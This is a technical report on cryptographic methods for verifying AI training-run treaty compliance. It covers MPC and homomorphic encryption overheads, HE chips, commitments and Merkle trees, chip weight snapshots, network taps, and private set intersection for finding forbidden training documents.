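Martic, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind made an early version of the argument in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (2018). They looked for a way to let several parties train a model together so that each had to consent to every step. They ruled out both techniques for large networks because each multiplication would take more than 1,000 times the computation with HE, and more than 24 times the computation plus at least 16 bytes of communication with MPC.

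The MPC part of that reasoning is out of date. Llama's training involved about $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ multiplications, so at 16 bytes each the traffic would be $3 \times 10^{26}$ bytes. The estimate above is about 400 times lower because the parties can use one triple for a whole matrix product. But even the lower amount would take 14 years to send over an unusually good network, so the conclusion still holds.

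Martic and colleagues had a different purpose from an inspector, and they accepted that health researchers might gladly accept the overhead if they had no other way to train. Their own proposal gives each party some of the model's layers and has the parties pass unencrypted values to each other. This adds little overhead, but it protects a layer from the parties who lack it only to the extent that the layer is expensive to retrain. It would also expose hidden representations like those that Xie and colleagues used to copy an adapter.

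In 2023, Shavit applied the argument directly to inspections, objecting that the methods "cannot yet be scaled to cutting-edge model training". He did not rule out that the overhead could fall. His alternative is to recheck parts of the run without encryption, on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

Later assessments mostly concern other tasks. *Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (2024) calls HE, zero-knowledge proofs and confidential computing (the use of secure enclaves) "all currently intractable" for deployed AI. That was too pessimistic about enclaves, given the low overhead that Allen and colleagues report. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more favourable about enclaves. It says that zero-knowledge proofs, despite rapid progress, had "enormous compute overhead costs" as of early 2025 and do not hide the model's architecture.

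Al Badawi and colleagues are more positive about HE. They consider encrypted inference feasible in principle for large models but still impractical for many services that people use directly. The same slowdown is less of an obstacle in an inspection, because an inspector could wait weeks for a result while chatbot users expect an answer within seconds, but a wait of 14 or 2,700 years would still be too long.

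Shavit thinks developers would comply much more easily with an overhead of 1% per dollar of training compute than with one of 20%. Even the best-case MPC slowdown, a factor of 65, is far above both figures. He also cites the history of arms control as a sign that very strict verification can make states less likely to comply.

The need to protect all the arithmetic is easier to avoid, because many claims about a run do not depend on every step, and an inspector can recheck a random sample. Future overhead depends on chips, model design and how quickly the methods improve.

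### Chips for encrypted computation

Intel has built a chip called Heracles specifically for HE. It supports CKKS and has 48 GB of fast memory. Intel says it runs seven basic operations 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as a 24-core Xeon server processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it*. In a live demonstration described in Root.cz's *Intel předvedl čip pro výpočty se šifrovanými daty*, Heracles checked a voter's encrypted ballot in 14 microseconds, while a Xeon took 15 milliseconds.

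Intel's speedup of 5,000 compares Heracles with a Xeon, a general-purpose processor. GPUs already run HE much faster than a Xeon does, and the experiments with encrypted fine-tuning used GPUs, so their slowdowns already include most of that advantage. Applying the full speedup to the slowdown of 10,000 would therefore wrongly suggest that HE takes only twice as long as plain computation. An inspector would also need to compare Heracles with the AI chips that a developer uses for plain training, which are far faster than a Xeon.

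The improvement over GPUs is much smaller. *WHET* (2026) describes a chip design that is 12.2 to 15.3 times as fast as Theodosian, an HE program running on Nvidia's B200 GPU. The chip would bootstrap a CKKS ciphertext in 0.915 milliseconds, 1.51 times as fast as the previous best design. *FHECore* (2026) proposes adding a special unit to Nvidia's older A100 GPU so that it would run complete HE programs 2.12 times as fast on average. Both results are for proposed hardware, and researchers usually get such figures from simulation, so a manufactured chip might not reach them.

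Other companies and institutes are working on HE chips. In February 2026 the US company Niobium signed a contract worth about $6.9 million to develop a commercial one, according to Evertiq's *SemiFive secures design win with Niobium for FHE accelerator* (2026). In China, the developers of the ChainMaker blockchain system claim that their chip is over ten times as efficient as leading existing designs. 田 (2026), in *“长安链”攻克同态加密计算加速芯片关键技术*, reports this claim but does not name those designs.

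| Hardware | Stage | Reported speedup | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heracles | Working chip | 1,074 to 5,547 | 24-core Xeon |
| *WHET* | Design | 12.2 to 15.3 | HE software on a B200 GPU |
| *FHECore* | Proposed addition to a GPU | 2.12 | Unmodified A100 GPU |
| ChainMaker chip | Developers' claim | Over 10 | Existing designs, not named |
| Niobium's chip | In development in February 2026 | None given | |

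If a manufactured HE chip were 15 times as fast as a current GPU, a slowdown of 10,000 would fall to about 670, and a 100-day run would take about 180 years. Most of these gains come from specialization, which a manufacturer can exploit only once. After that, better manufacturing will speed up both HE chips and ordinary AI chips, so the ratio between their speeds may change little. HE chips also don't relieve the main bottleneck in MPC, which is the network.

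### Models designed for inspection

Changing the model could save more than changing the chip, at least under MPC. Attention scores account for 34 of the 40 GB of traffic per token in Llama's forward pass. Some models use attention that doesn't compute a score for every pair of tokens. If the rest of the traffic stayed the same, such a model with Llama's other dimensions would need about $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ bytes, which the 16,384 links could send in two years.

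The developer could also replace SiLU with ReLU, a simpler function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU needs one comparison and one multiplication in the forward pass and another multiplication in the backward pass, which together take about 0.26 kilobytes of traffic. Communication for the activations would then take six months, and adding the optimizer and the products with secret weights would bring the total to about 11 months. The 64-bit arithmetic would take far longer, nearly 8 years, so the parties would need smaller integers or chips with fast circuits for large ones.

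A developer gets these savings only if it trains its real model this way from the start. Developers choose their designs for performance, and a design that suits MPC may perform worse. The model that Rho and colleagues redesigned for HE performed worse even before encryption. A treaty could require every frontier developer to accept the same disadvantage, but states would then have to negotiate over model design as well as inspections.

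### How far costs would have to fall

The improvement needed depends on how much extra the developer and inspector are willing to pay. With a surcharge of 100%, the run and its inspection together can cost twice as much as the run alone. If the developer trains the model only once, entirely under HE, the slowdown then has to fall to a factor of 2. With a surcharge of 10%, it has to fall to a factor of 1.1.

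Two-party MPC cannot keep the overhead to 10% on comparable hardware. Both parties have to compute every matrix product on their own shares, so they need two clusters instead of one. Even with no slowdown, the second cluster would add 100% overhead.

Training normally and then repeating the run under protection costs more than protecting the original run, because the developer pays for both runs. A 100% surcharge would cover a repeat under homomorphic encryption only if the encryption added no cost.

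The table assumes the parties train once, under protection, on hardware comparable to the original cluster. The last column gives the yearly improvement needed to reach 100% overhead in five years.

| Method | Slowdown now | Improvement needed for 100% | Improvement needed for 10% | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC, semi-honest, with dealer and 16,384 links | 65 | 65 times | Impossible | 2.3 times |
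| MPC, malicious security, no dealer, same links | 430 to 2,200 | 430 to 2,200 times | Impossible | 3.4 to 4.6 times |
| HE, at the inference slowdown | 10,000 | 5,000 times | 9,100 times | 5.5 times |
| HE, at FELID's training slowdown | 2.2 million | 1.1 million times | 2 million times | 16 times |

The second row multiplies the earlier estimate for doing without a dealer by the one for malicious security, so it may count some of the overhead twice. The MPC rows leave out the dealer's computing and the 16,384 links, both of which would add to the surcharge.

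FELID's eightfold speedup over Rho and colleagues' method from two years earlier is one measure of the current pace, about 2.8 times per year. At that rate, HE's slowdown would fall from 10,000 times to 2 times in about eight years, or from 2.2 million times to 2 times in about 13. That pace would be hard to sustain, because early improvements often come from fixing obvious inefficiencies, such as unused slots in ciphertexts.

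For now, an inspector could protect only a tiny part of a run. With a budget of 1% of the training cost, HE running 10,000 times slower would cover about a millionth of the computation, or roughly one of Llama's 1.2 million steps. The best-case MPC system would cover about 90 steps, and a system with malicious security and no dealer would cover between 3 and 13.

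## Tying the secret inputs to the run that took place

Suppose a developer has trained one model on documents that a treaty forbids, and a small, harmless model on a clean dataset that it has kept. The developer and an inspector run an MPC protocol with malicious security to search the training text for forbidden documents, and the developer enters the clean dataset. The protocol correctly finds no forbidden documents in that dataset, but the inspector needed to check the data used to train the first model.

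Malicious security doesn't help here, just as it didn't with the false compute total earlier. A false input can also be very close to the true one. In *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security*, Agrawal, Bell and colleagues changed a single parameter of a fair model and got an unfair model with higher accuracy.

The remedy has two parts. During training, the developer commits to its data and weights so that it can't replace them later. At the inspection, the joint protocol checks the secret inputs against those commitments. (The authentication codes in SPDZ only stop a party from altering a number after entering it.)

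### Commitments and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit value. Nobody knows how to find two files with the same SHA-256 value, so a developer who has published the hash of one file can't later pass off another as the original. An inspector who guessed the file's contents could confirm the guess by hashing it, so the developer adds a long, secret random number to the file before hashing it.

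A Merkle tree lets the inspector check part of a dataset without having all of it, which a single hash of the whole dataset would not allow. The developer hashes each item, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value remains. The developer only has to publish this last value, called the root.

In this example, four batches of training text have the hashes 17, 42, 8 and 60. The hash of a pair $(a, b)$ is $a^2 + 7b$ modulo 101, a toy rule that keeps the numbers short but would be easy to cheat.

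| Value | Calculation | Result modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | $17^2 + 7 \times 42 = 583$ | 78 |
| Second pair | $8^2 + 7 \times 60 = 484$ | 80 |
| Root | $78^2 + 7 \times 80 = 6{,}644$ | 79 |

To prove that the third batch belongs to the tree, the developer shows that batch and supplies the numbers 60 and 78. The inspector hashes the batch to get 8, combines 8 with 60 to get 80, and combines 78 with 80 to get 79, the published root. If the developer showed a different batch with hash 10, the inspector would get 28. The proof stays short for large trees. For the 1.2 million batches in Llama's training run, it would take 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

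In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang describe a scheme in which a frontier developer would publish one hash before training, covering the architecture, the dataset and the initial weights. During training, its GPUs would hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. They estimate that this would add 0.5% to 1.5% to the cost of the run, but nobody has tried it at frontier scale. The developer would also have to store the hashed data. One copy of Llama's 405 billion weights takes 810 GB, so keeping a copy from each of 100 steps would take 81 TB.

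Committing to the batches in advance makes a false record harder to build. Shavit notes that the developer doesn't yet know which weights the training will produce, so it can't design a false list of batches that leads to them. Advance commitment doesn't easily extend to reinforcement learning in which the model generates training data during the run, because that data doesn't exist at the start.

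### Hashing inside a joint computation

The simplest way to check an input is to hash it again under MPC and compare the result with the published value. This generates a lot of network traffic, because a hash function uses thousands of AND gates to mix its input bits.

Archer, Arribas Abril, Lu and colleagues, in *'Bristol Fashion' MPC Circuits*, list 22,573 AND gates and 110,644 XOR gates for one 64-byte block of SHA-256. In a garbled circuit, XOR gates need no traffic. With the method that Zahur, Rosulek and Evans (2014), in *Two Halves Make a Whole*, introduced, each AND gate needs two ciphertexts, or 32 bytes at the usual security level. Hashing Llama's weights would therefore take

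$$\frac{8.1 \times 10^{11}}{64} \times 22{,}573 \times 32 \approx 9.1 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes},$$

or about 9 petabytes. One 400-gigabit link could carry that in two days if the processors kept up. The fast network in VeilTune's tests would need more than nine months.

Rosulek and Roy's *Three Halves Make a Whole?* cuts each AND gate to about 25 bytes, which would lower the total to 7 petabytes. Gates may not get much smaller, because Baek and Kim's *Can We Beat Three Halves Lower Bound?* (2024) proves a minimum size for a large class of practical garbling schemes.

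If the parties have a dealer, they can hash secret-shared bits instead. Each party then sends two bits per AND gate, or 71 TB in total. But the dealer must supply $2.9 \times 10^{14}$ one-bit triples, and each block of SHA-256 takes 1,607 rounds of messages.

Another option is a hash function with fewer AND gates. The table is based on Agrawal and colleagues' gate counts for every function except SHA-256, and on an assumed 32 bytes per gate.

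| Hash function | AND gates per input bit | Traffic for 810 GB | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | 44 | 9.1 petabytes | Traffic |
| SHA3-256 | 35 | 7.3 petabytes | Traffic |
| LowMCHash-256 | 14 | 2.9 petabytes | New, with doubts about its security |
| Indexed hash | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 petabytes | Catches a false input only about half the time |

Entering the weights into the circuit adds another 0.1 petabytes whichever function the parties choose, because each input bit needs a 16-byte label.

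Agrawal and colleagues designed the indexed hash. The developer publishes a list of hashes of its input, one for each index number. At the inspection, the inspector picks one index at random and the parties compute only that hash. A false input can match at most about half of the list, so a developer who uses one has roughly an even chance of getting caught. That might deter a developer who expects many inspections, since the same false input would pass ten inspections only about one time in a thousand. In tests, the method was 60 times faster than SHA3 and used 36 times less communication. However, committing to an input of a million bits took up to 15 minutes, and Llama's weights come to 6.5 trillion bits.

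### Checking one random point

Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, found a way to avoid hashing under MPC altogether. Their system, Arc, treats the secret numbers $x_1, \ldots, x_d$ as the coefficients of a polynomial,

$$g(B) = x_1B + x_2B^2 + \cdots + x_dB^d.$$

The developer publishes a polynomial commitment, a short value that fixes $g$ and later lets the developer prove what $g$ equals at any point. The inspection then goes like this:

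1. The developer secret-shares its numbers and a random mask $\omega$, and commits to the mask.
2. The parties jointly choose a random point $\beta$.
3. Each party computes its share of $\rho = \omega + g(\beta)$ from the numbers entered in the first step. The computation is local, so it needs no messages. The parties then open $\rho$.
4. The developer proves that the polynomial and mask it committed to also give $\rho$ at $\beta$.

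Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 101, and the developer committed to the numbers 3, 1 and 4 but enters 3, 2 and 4. The mask is 20 and the random point is 5. The committed polynomial gives $3 \times 5 + 1 \times 25 + 4 \times 125 = 540$, which is 35 modulo 101, or 55 with the mask. The entered numbers give 60, or 80 with the mask, so to pass, the developer would have to prove that the committed polynomial with the mask also gives 80, which is false.

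Two different polynomials of this kind can agree on at most $d$ points. With a prime of more than 250 bits, there are so many possible points that a cheating developer has practically no chance of passing the check, even with 405 billion coefficients. The check catches a change to a single weight as reliably as it catches a swap to a different model. The mask hides $g(\beta)$, so the inspector learns nothing about the weights.

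Arc uses a commitment scheme called KZG, which lets the inspector verify the proof with one equation, however many weights there are. KZG depends on public parameters made from a secret number, and anyone who knew that number could forge proofs. Two rival states would therefore have to generate the parameters together, so that neither learns the number. Some other schemes need no such secret, but the inspector's work grows with the number of weights.

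### What Arc adds to a training run

Lycklama and colleagues compared Arc with SHA3 and with Pedersen commitments, which commit to every number separately. They trained four models across three computing parties on a local network, with semi-honest security. The last three columns give the time each kind of check adds.

| Model | Weights | Training under MPC | Arc | SHA3 | Pedersen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
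| Logistic regression on income data | 3,000 | 119 seconds | 5 seconds | 545 seconds | 570 seconds |
| LeNet on handwritten digits | 431,000 | 123 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours | 22 hours |
| AlexNet on small photographs | 3.9 million | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours | 8 days |
| BERT on questions and answers | 85 million | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

The BERT figures are extrapolated from part of a run. With Arc, each training receipt takes 496 bytes regardless of model size.

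The 16-week figure for Pedersen commitments overstates the time they would need in an inspection. Most of that time was spent committing to the newly trained weights under MPC, but a frontier developer trains outside MPC and can make its commitments there too. When Lycklama and colleagues measured audits of finished models, Pedersen commitments beat SHA3 for larger models and came close to Arc. Their remaining disadvantage is the size of their receipts, which was 11 GB for one BERT prediction, compared with 720 bytes for Arc.

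Even with Arc, checking the inputs took at least ten times as long as running the model once, and up to a few minutes for BERT. Converting the shares took between 35% and 66% of that time. KZG needs arithmetic modulo a particular large prime instead of $2^{64}$, so the parties have to break every number into bits and rebuild it.

For AlexNet's 3.9 million weights, the conversion took 25 seconds with malicious security. At that rate, 405 billion weights would take 30 days on one server per party, or about seven hours on 100 servers per party. This estimate assumes the same three-party setup, and a developer and inspector alone would need a slower protocol. Still, the check looks practical if the parties run it once and use the same shared weights for all their questions.

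Commitments also limit what a developer can gain by disconnecting. If an inspection is abandoned, the parties can start again, and the commitment check forces the developer to enter the same inputs. In Arc, the parties use a fast protocol unless someone aborts, then switch to a slower one that identifies the party responsible.

### Who vouches for the commitments

Arc ties the inspection to the commitments, but the commitments could describe a made-up run. In Arc's usual setting, several parties, at least one of them honest, train the model under MPC and sign the commitments together. If the model is trained in the clear, Arc requires a zero-knowledge proof of the whole training run, which nobody can yet produce at frontier scale.

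Even that proof would not establish which run took place. Lycklama and colleagues' security definition covers an adversary who controls all the data, all the training computers and the finished model. It allows the adversary to train a second model on a dataset of its choice and have the system accept that model. A frontier developer that trains on its own cluster is in this position.

Other work relies on signatures. *Improved Signature Schemes for Secure Multi-Party Computation with Certified Inputs* (Blanton and Jeong, 2018) adapts two signature schemes so that parties can prove under MPC that their inputs have been certified. *Compute, but Verify* (Dutta, Ganesh and colleagues, 2022) proposes a general method for running MPC on inputs that a certification authority has signed. Signatures work well for a bank statement or a medical record, which an outside body issued. Nobody outside the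 company has seen a frontier model's weights, so the signature would have to come from a device that was present during training.

Shavit proposes having the AI chips themselves take snapshots of the model's weights during training. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly halts the computation and copies the part of the weights in the chip's memory to the developer's storage. The chip either keeps a hash of the copy or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the inspector trusts. The timing must be random; otherwise, the developer could load false weights just before each snapshot. Later, the developer must produce a training record that accounts for every snapshot the inspector asks about.

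The inspector needs to examine only a few chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 Nvidia H100s and the limit on a training run is $1.27 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Shavit's calculation is for a run that reaches at least twice the limit, so that there is plenty of time for snapshots after the violation. That second half would occupy about 4,000 of the chips, or 4%, for a year. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those 4,000 will have taken at least one in any 30-day period. Each chip that the inspector examines therefore has a 3.8% chance of exposing the run. With 60 chips a year, the chance of catching it is

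$$1 - (1 - 0.038)^{60} \approx 0.90.$$

Smaller runs are harder to find. With a limit of about $10^{25}$ FLOP, the same company would need 771 inspections a year.

Since the owner could physically attack the chips, Shavit also wants inspectors to look for signs of tampering. A subtler danger is a false training record that fits a genuine snapshot. In the crudest version, the owner claims that the snapshot shows the random starting weights, before any training. Inspectors could rule that out by requiring every run to start from weights that a standard random generator produces from a short seed. But Shavit found no method that provably stops every such forgery, and left the problem open.

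### Watching the network

The inspector could also install its own equipment. When many chips train a model together, they exchange gradients and other values over the data center's network. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a passive network tap that copies this traffic and hashes it into a Merkle tree. If the inspector later questions a step, the developer repeats it and shows that it produces the same messages. Without an independent record like this, they say, a developer could fabricate a consistent set of commitments for a computation that never happened.

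The repeated step has to match bit for bit, but GPUs normally add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding. On a model with 7 billion weights, forcing a fixed order slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2%. The taps capture only traffic between servers, so they miss the large amount of data that chips in the same server exchange over direct links. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about three years. Their design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

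*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft by Cankaya that invites criticism, proposes a similar plan for rival states. The inspector receives only signed hashes from the taps, while the developer keeps the recorded traffic and must later submit random samples of it. Several simple devices from different supply chains compute each hash, so neither side has to trust a single manufacturer. The plan depends on guards, cameras and regular checks of the cabling. It also needs an agreed procedure for hash mismatches, because either cheating or a random hardware error could cause one.

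If these devices record SHA-256 hashes, a joint protocol that checks all the weights against them needs the 9 petabytes of traffic again. The parties could avoid most of this traffic by spot-checking. Suppose the device split the weights into 1 MB chunks and hashed each one. Once the developer has entered all the weights, the inspector picks 459 chunks at random and the parties hash only those. This takes about 5 TB of traffic and has a 99% chance of exposing a developer who altered 1% of the chunks. A different model would almost certainly fail the check, but a change to a single weight would probably pass. A device that made polynomial commitments instead would let the parties use Arc's check on every weight, but it would need much more computing power during the run.

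### Runs that nobody declared

A developer could pass all of these checks on its declared run while training a forbidden model in another building. Commitments, proofs and joint computations cover only the records the developer enters, and taps and snapshots cover only the chips that have them. Shavit makes this point about companies that publish hashes of their training records, which "would not prove the companies *hadn't also* trained undisclosed models".

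He proposes a directory of who owns every AI chip. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips at the 14-nanometer scale or finer, which efficient training requires. An international body would monitor those factories and track each chip to its final owner. Inspectors would then ask to see randomly chosen chips to check that the owner hasn't secretly sold them.

Such a directory would have gaps. By 2023, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to find them all. Shavit would also exempt some chips at first, because firmware can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modeling. For monitored chips, Cankaya proposes separate defenses against hidden work, including accounting for how much computing the hardware could have done and wiping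 its memory.

The commitments also don't show who or what produced the training data. If a developer trains a permitted model on text that an undeclared model wrote, the hashes will still match and the declared training steps will still be genuine.

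## Comparing totals and matching fingerprints

Some claims about a training run concern only its records, so the parties can check them without running the model. They exchange a few kilobytes of messages to compare a compute total with a cap, and only terabytes even to search a frontier training set for forbidden documents.

### Adding secret totals

Suppose a treaty limits the compute that a country's three AI developers may use for training in a year to $10^{26}$ FLOP in total. Each developer wants to hide its own figure from the other two and from the inspector. The inspector runs one server, and a body that the developers trust runs another. Each developer splits its total into two shares and sends one to each server. In units of $10^{24}$ FLOP, and in a ring of 1,000 elements to keep the numbers short, the calculation might look like this:

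| | Total | Share on the developers' server | Share on the inspector's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 31 | 204 | 827 |
| Developer B | 42 | 615 | 427 |
| Developer C | 19 | 750 | 269 |
| Sum modulo 1,000 | 92 | 569 | 523 |
| After subtracting the cap of 100 | −8 | 469 | 523 |

Each server adds its own column, and the developers' server subtracts the cap, so none of this requires messages between them. The last two shares add up to 992, which stands for −8 because the upper half of the ring represents negative numbers. The servers never open that value. They run the comparison protocol described earlier on it and learn only that it is negative, so the total is below the cap. (A real system would use 64-bit numbers and count in units of, say, $10^{15}$ FLOP, because $10^{26}$ itself doesn't fit in 64 bits.)

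The comparison takes 432 bytes with a dealer, as in the training experiments. Without a dealer, the servers can use a garbled circuit. Comparing two 64-bit numbers this way takes 64 AND gates at 32 bytes each, or 2,048 bytes, plus another 2,048 bytes for the labels of the input bits. *CrypTFlow2* (Rathee, Rathee and colleagues, 2020) uses oblivious transfer to cut the 4,096-byte total to about a quarter, but it needs more rounds.

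| Method | Traffic for one 64-bit comparison | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean sharing with a dealer | 432 bytes | 7 |
| Garbled circuit | 4,096 bytes | 2 |
| Rathee and colleagues | Under 1,136 bytes | 6 |

The servers also need some oblivious transfers first. Ling, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Than Ever*, measured about 4 kilobytes of traffic for 128 of them, so the setup for a single comparison can take more traffic than the comparison itself. All of these figures are for semi-honest security. De Viti and colleagues attribute the limited use of MPC in practice to its high overhead, especially with malicious security, but even a hundredfold increase in traffic here would total less than a megabyte.

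Getting true totals is the hard part. A developer could enter a negative number to cancel out part of the others' compute, but the servers can prevent this with one extra comparison per developer. They can't detect a false number that is plausible, so the totals need to come from committed records. A total can also be false if it leaves out a data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that training spread over many small clusters is becoming more successful, which makes hidden sites harder to find. It suggests looking for them with inspections, infrared satellite images and the records of companies that supply data centers.

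### Auctions and wage statistics

MPC has handled computations of this kind outside the laboratory since January 2008, when Danish farmers used it to trade contracts for growing sugar beet. About 1,200 farmers submitted secret bids. The sugar company Danisco, the growers' association and a research group ran the auction jointly, so none of them saw an individual bid. In a survey of MPC systems that have run on real data, Talviste, of the Estonian company Cybernetica, lists the auction as the first large-scale practical use.

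The Boston Women's Workforce Council has used MPC to study pay gaps. Each employer enters its employees' earnings, grouped by gender and job category, and the council sees only the totals across all employers. More than 100 employers took part in 2017. Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues designed the software for groups with little expertise and no special equipment, as they describe in *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application*. The Open Data Institute's *PETs in Practice* (2024) offers the project as an example for other nonprofits.

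These projects show that ordinary organizations can add and compare secret numbers, but both used semi-honest protocols, and false inputs were less of a concern. A farmer who entered a false bid risked having to trade at that price, while a developer gains from entering a false compute total if nobody finds out.

### Checking that two models are the same

An inspector may want to know whether the model it tested, or the one customers use, is the one the developer committed to after training. It is usually enough for the developer to publish the SHA-256 hash of the finished weights, and for whoever runs the test to hash the file they load and compare the two values. Nobody can guess billions of weights, so the hash reveals only whether two files are identical.

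This check fails if even one bit has changed. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer bits before deploying it, so an honest developer's deployed file may not match the one from training. A mismatch doesn't show whether the developer rounded the weights, trained them further or swapped in another model. The developer can deal with this by committing to every version separately and letting a machine that both sides trust repeat the rounding.

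Two parties need a private equality test when one of them wants to keep its hash secret. For example, an intelligence service may have obtained a model from a secret source and want to know whether it is the developer's. If the service shows the developer the model's hash, the developer can find out which version leaked. The hash of a small secret, such as a training setting with only a thousand possible values, also has to stay hidden, because the other side could find the value by hashing every possibility.

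In one simple test, the parties secret-share their values $x$ and $y$ modulo a large prime and jointly pick a random number $r$ that neither of them knows. They then compute and open $r(x-y)$. If the values are equal, the result is 0. Otherwise it is a random number from which nobody can tell how far apart they are. Modulo 101, with $x = 37$, $y = 40$ and $r = 58$, $r(x-y)$ is $-174$, so the parties would open 28.

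The test takes a single multiplication of secrets. *Faster Secure Comparisons with Offline Phase* (2022) describes a method that takes one multiplication, three additions and one round of messages after a preparatory phase. Even a garbled circuit needs only about 16 kilobytes to compare two 256-bit hashes. As with the compute total, the developer could enter the committed hash twice, so the hash of the deployed model has to come from equipment that the developer doesn't control.

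### Counting matches between two lists

Private set intersection (PSI) lets the parties search for forbidden documents while avoiding nearly all the equality tests needed to compare every pair of document hashes. With a million forbidden documents and a billion training documents, comparing every pair would take $10^{15}$ tests. In the basic form of PSI, one or both parties learn which items appear on both lists. In the count-only form, they learn just the number of matches, which protects more of the developer's data.

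Ling and colleagues' count-only protocol works as follows, if the inspector is the party that receives the count:

1. The parties set up a table with 1.27 slots for every forbidden document. Three public hash functions assign each document three possible slots. The inspector places each of its documents in one of the three, and the developer places each of its own in all three, so a document on both lists meets itself in some slot.
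2. The inspector receives 128 pairs of random keys. By oblivious transfer, the developer gets one key from each pair, and the inspector doesn't know which.
3. For each forbidden document, the inspector computes a one-bit hash with each key in a pair and takes the XOR of the two bits. It packs the resulting 128-bit strings into a compact lookup table and sends this to the developer. Looking up a forbidden document returns its string, and looking up anything else returns unrelated bits. The developer can't tell the difference, because it lacks one key from every pair.
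4. For each training document, the developer computes the 128 one-bit hashes with the keys it has. Wherever it has the second key of a pair, it also XORs in the bit from the lookup table.
5. The developer picks a random number for each slot, masks it with the strings for its documents in that slot, and sends the results in another lookup table. The inspector can remove the mask only if its own document in that slot is also one of the developer's.
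6. The parties run a private equality test on their two numbers for every slot. They keep the results secret-shared, add them up and open only the total.

Step 4 works because a developer with either key ends up with the bit from the first key. Suppose the first key gives 1 for some forbidden document and the second gives 0, so the lookup table holds 1. A developer with the first key gets 1 directly. A developer with the second key gets 0 and XORs it with the 1 from the table, which also gives 1.

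Count-only protocols are easy to get wrong. *Mistakes of A Popular Protocol Calculating Private Set Intersection and Union Cardinality* (2022) found errors in a widely used one and proposed corrections. Ling and colleagues' protocol dates from February 2026, so other cryptographers have had little time to check it for errors.

### How large a search is practical

Ling and colleagues ran their tests on a laptop. Badrinarayanan, Kumaresan and colleagues from the payments company Visa used two clusters of six servers each in *A Plug-n-Play Framework for Scaling Private Set Intersection to Billion-sized Sets*.

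| Test | Items on each list | What it reveals | Security | Time on a local network | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | 16.8 million | Count | Semi-honest | 95 to 125 seconds | 2.8 to 3.5 GB |
| Ling and colleagues | 16.8 million | Matches | Malicious | 15 seconds | 0.5 to 0.6 GB |
| Ling and colleagues | 67 million and 65,536 | Matches | Malicious | 6 seconds | 1.0 GB |
| Badrinarayanan and colleagues | 1 billion | Matches | Semi-honest | 83 minutes | 12.1 GB for 100 million items |

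An earlier system took 34 hours to match two lists of a billion items. Badrinarayanan and colleagues cut this to 83 minutes by hashing the items, sorting them into 2,048 bins and matching the bins in parallel. Bins of different sizes would reveal something about the lists, so each party pads its bins with dummy items until all are the same size. Exchanging hashes with no protection took 74 minutes in the earlier tests, which ran on different hardware.

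Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion training tokens would make about 16 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. If the inspector's list were as long, and time and traffic grew in proportion to list length, Ling and colleagues' count-only protocol would take 25 to 33 hours on their laptop and 2.7 to 3.4 TB of traffic. That is less traffic than VeilTune needed for its training run on 32 film reviews. The parties would have to split the lists into bins to fit them in memory, then add up the counts from all the bins and reveal only the total, since a separate count for each bin would reveal more.

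An inspector's list would probably be far shorter. If it had a million forbidden documents, most of the traffic would come from the lookup table in step 5. By the protocol's formulas, that table takes about 23 bytes per training document, or 370 GB in all.

Malicious security is a bigger obstacle than size. The count-only protocol is secure only against semi-honest parties, so a cheating developer could hide matches. Ling and colleagues know of only one maliciously secure protocol that keeps the matches secret-shared, and they consider it impractical. By their comparison, it would take more than 100 times as long as their own protocol.

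The count also means little unless the developer enters the text it actually used. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes creating an independent record with devices that hash everything entering or leaving a data center.

### Near copies and false matches

A developer can defeat an exact hash by changing one character in each document. Companies that remove duplicates from training data already have a method, MinHash, for finding near copies. It splits a document into overlapping groups of words called shingles. A 500-word document has 498 three-word shingles, and changing one character affects only three of them.

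The similarity $J$ of two documents is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles in both combined. After the one-character change, $J$ is 495/501, or about 0.99. To estimate $J$ without comparing the texts, a program applies the same hash function to every shingle and keeps each document's smallest hash. The shingle with the smallest hash is equally likely to be any shingle from either document, so the two minimums match with probability $J$.

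The program repeats this with many hash functions and groups the minimums into bands. *PUFFER* (2026), a system for removing duplicates from growing datasets, turns each band into a 64-bit key and treats two documents as near copies if they share at least one key. With $B$ bands of $R$ minimums each, the probability of this is

$$1 - (1 - J^R)^B.$$

The keys are ordinary numbers, so the parties can enter them into a PSI protocol in place of exact hashes. The choice of $R$ makes a large difference:

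| Similarity $J$ | Chance of a match with 20 bands of 5 | Chance of a match with 20 bands of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 2 in a billion | 2 in $10^{19}$ |

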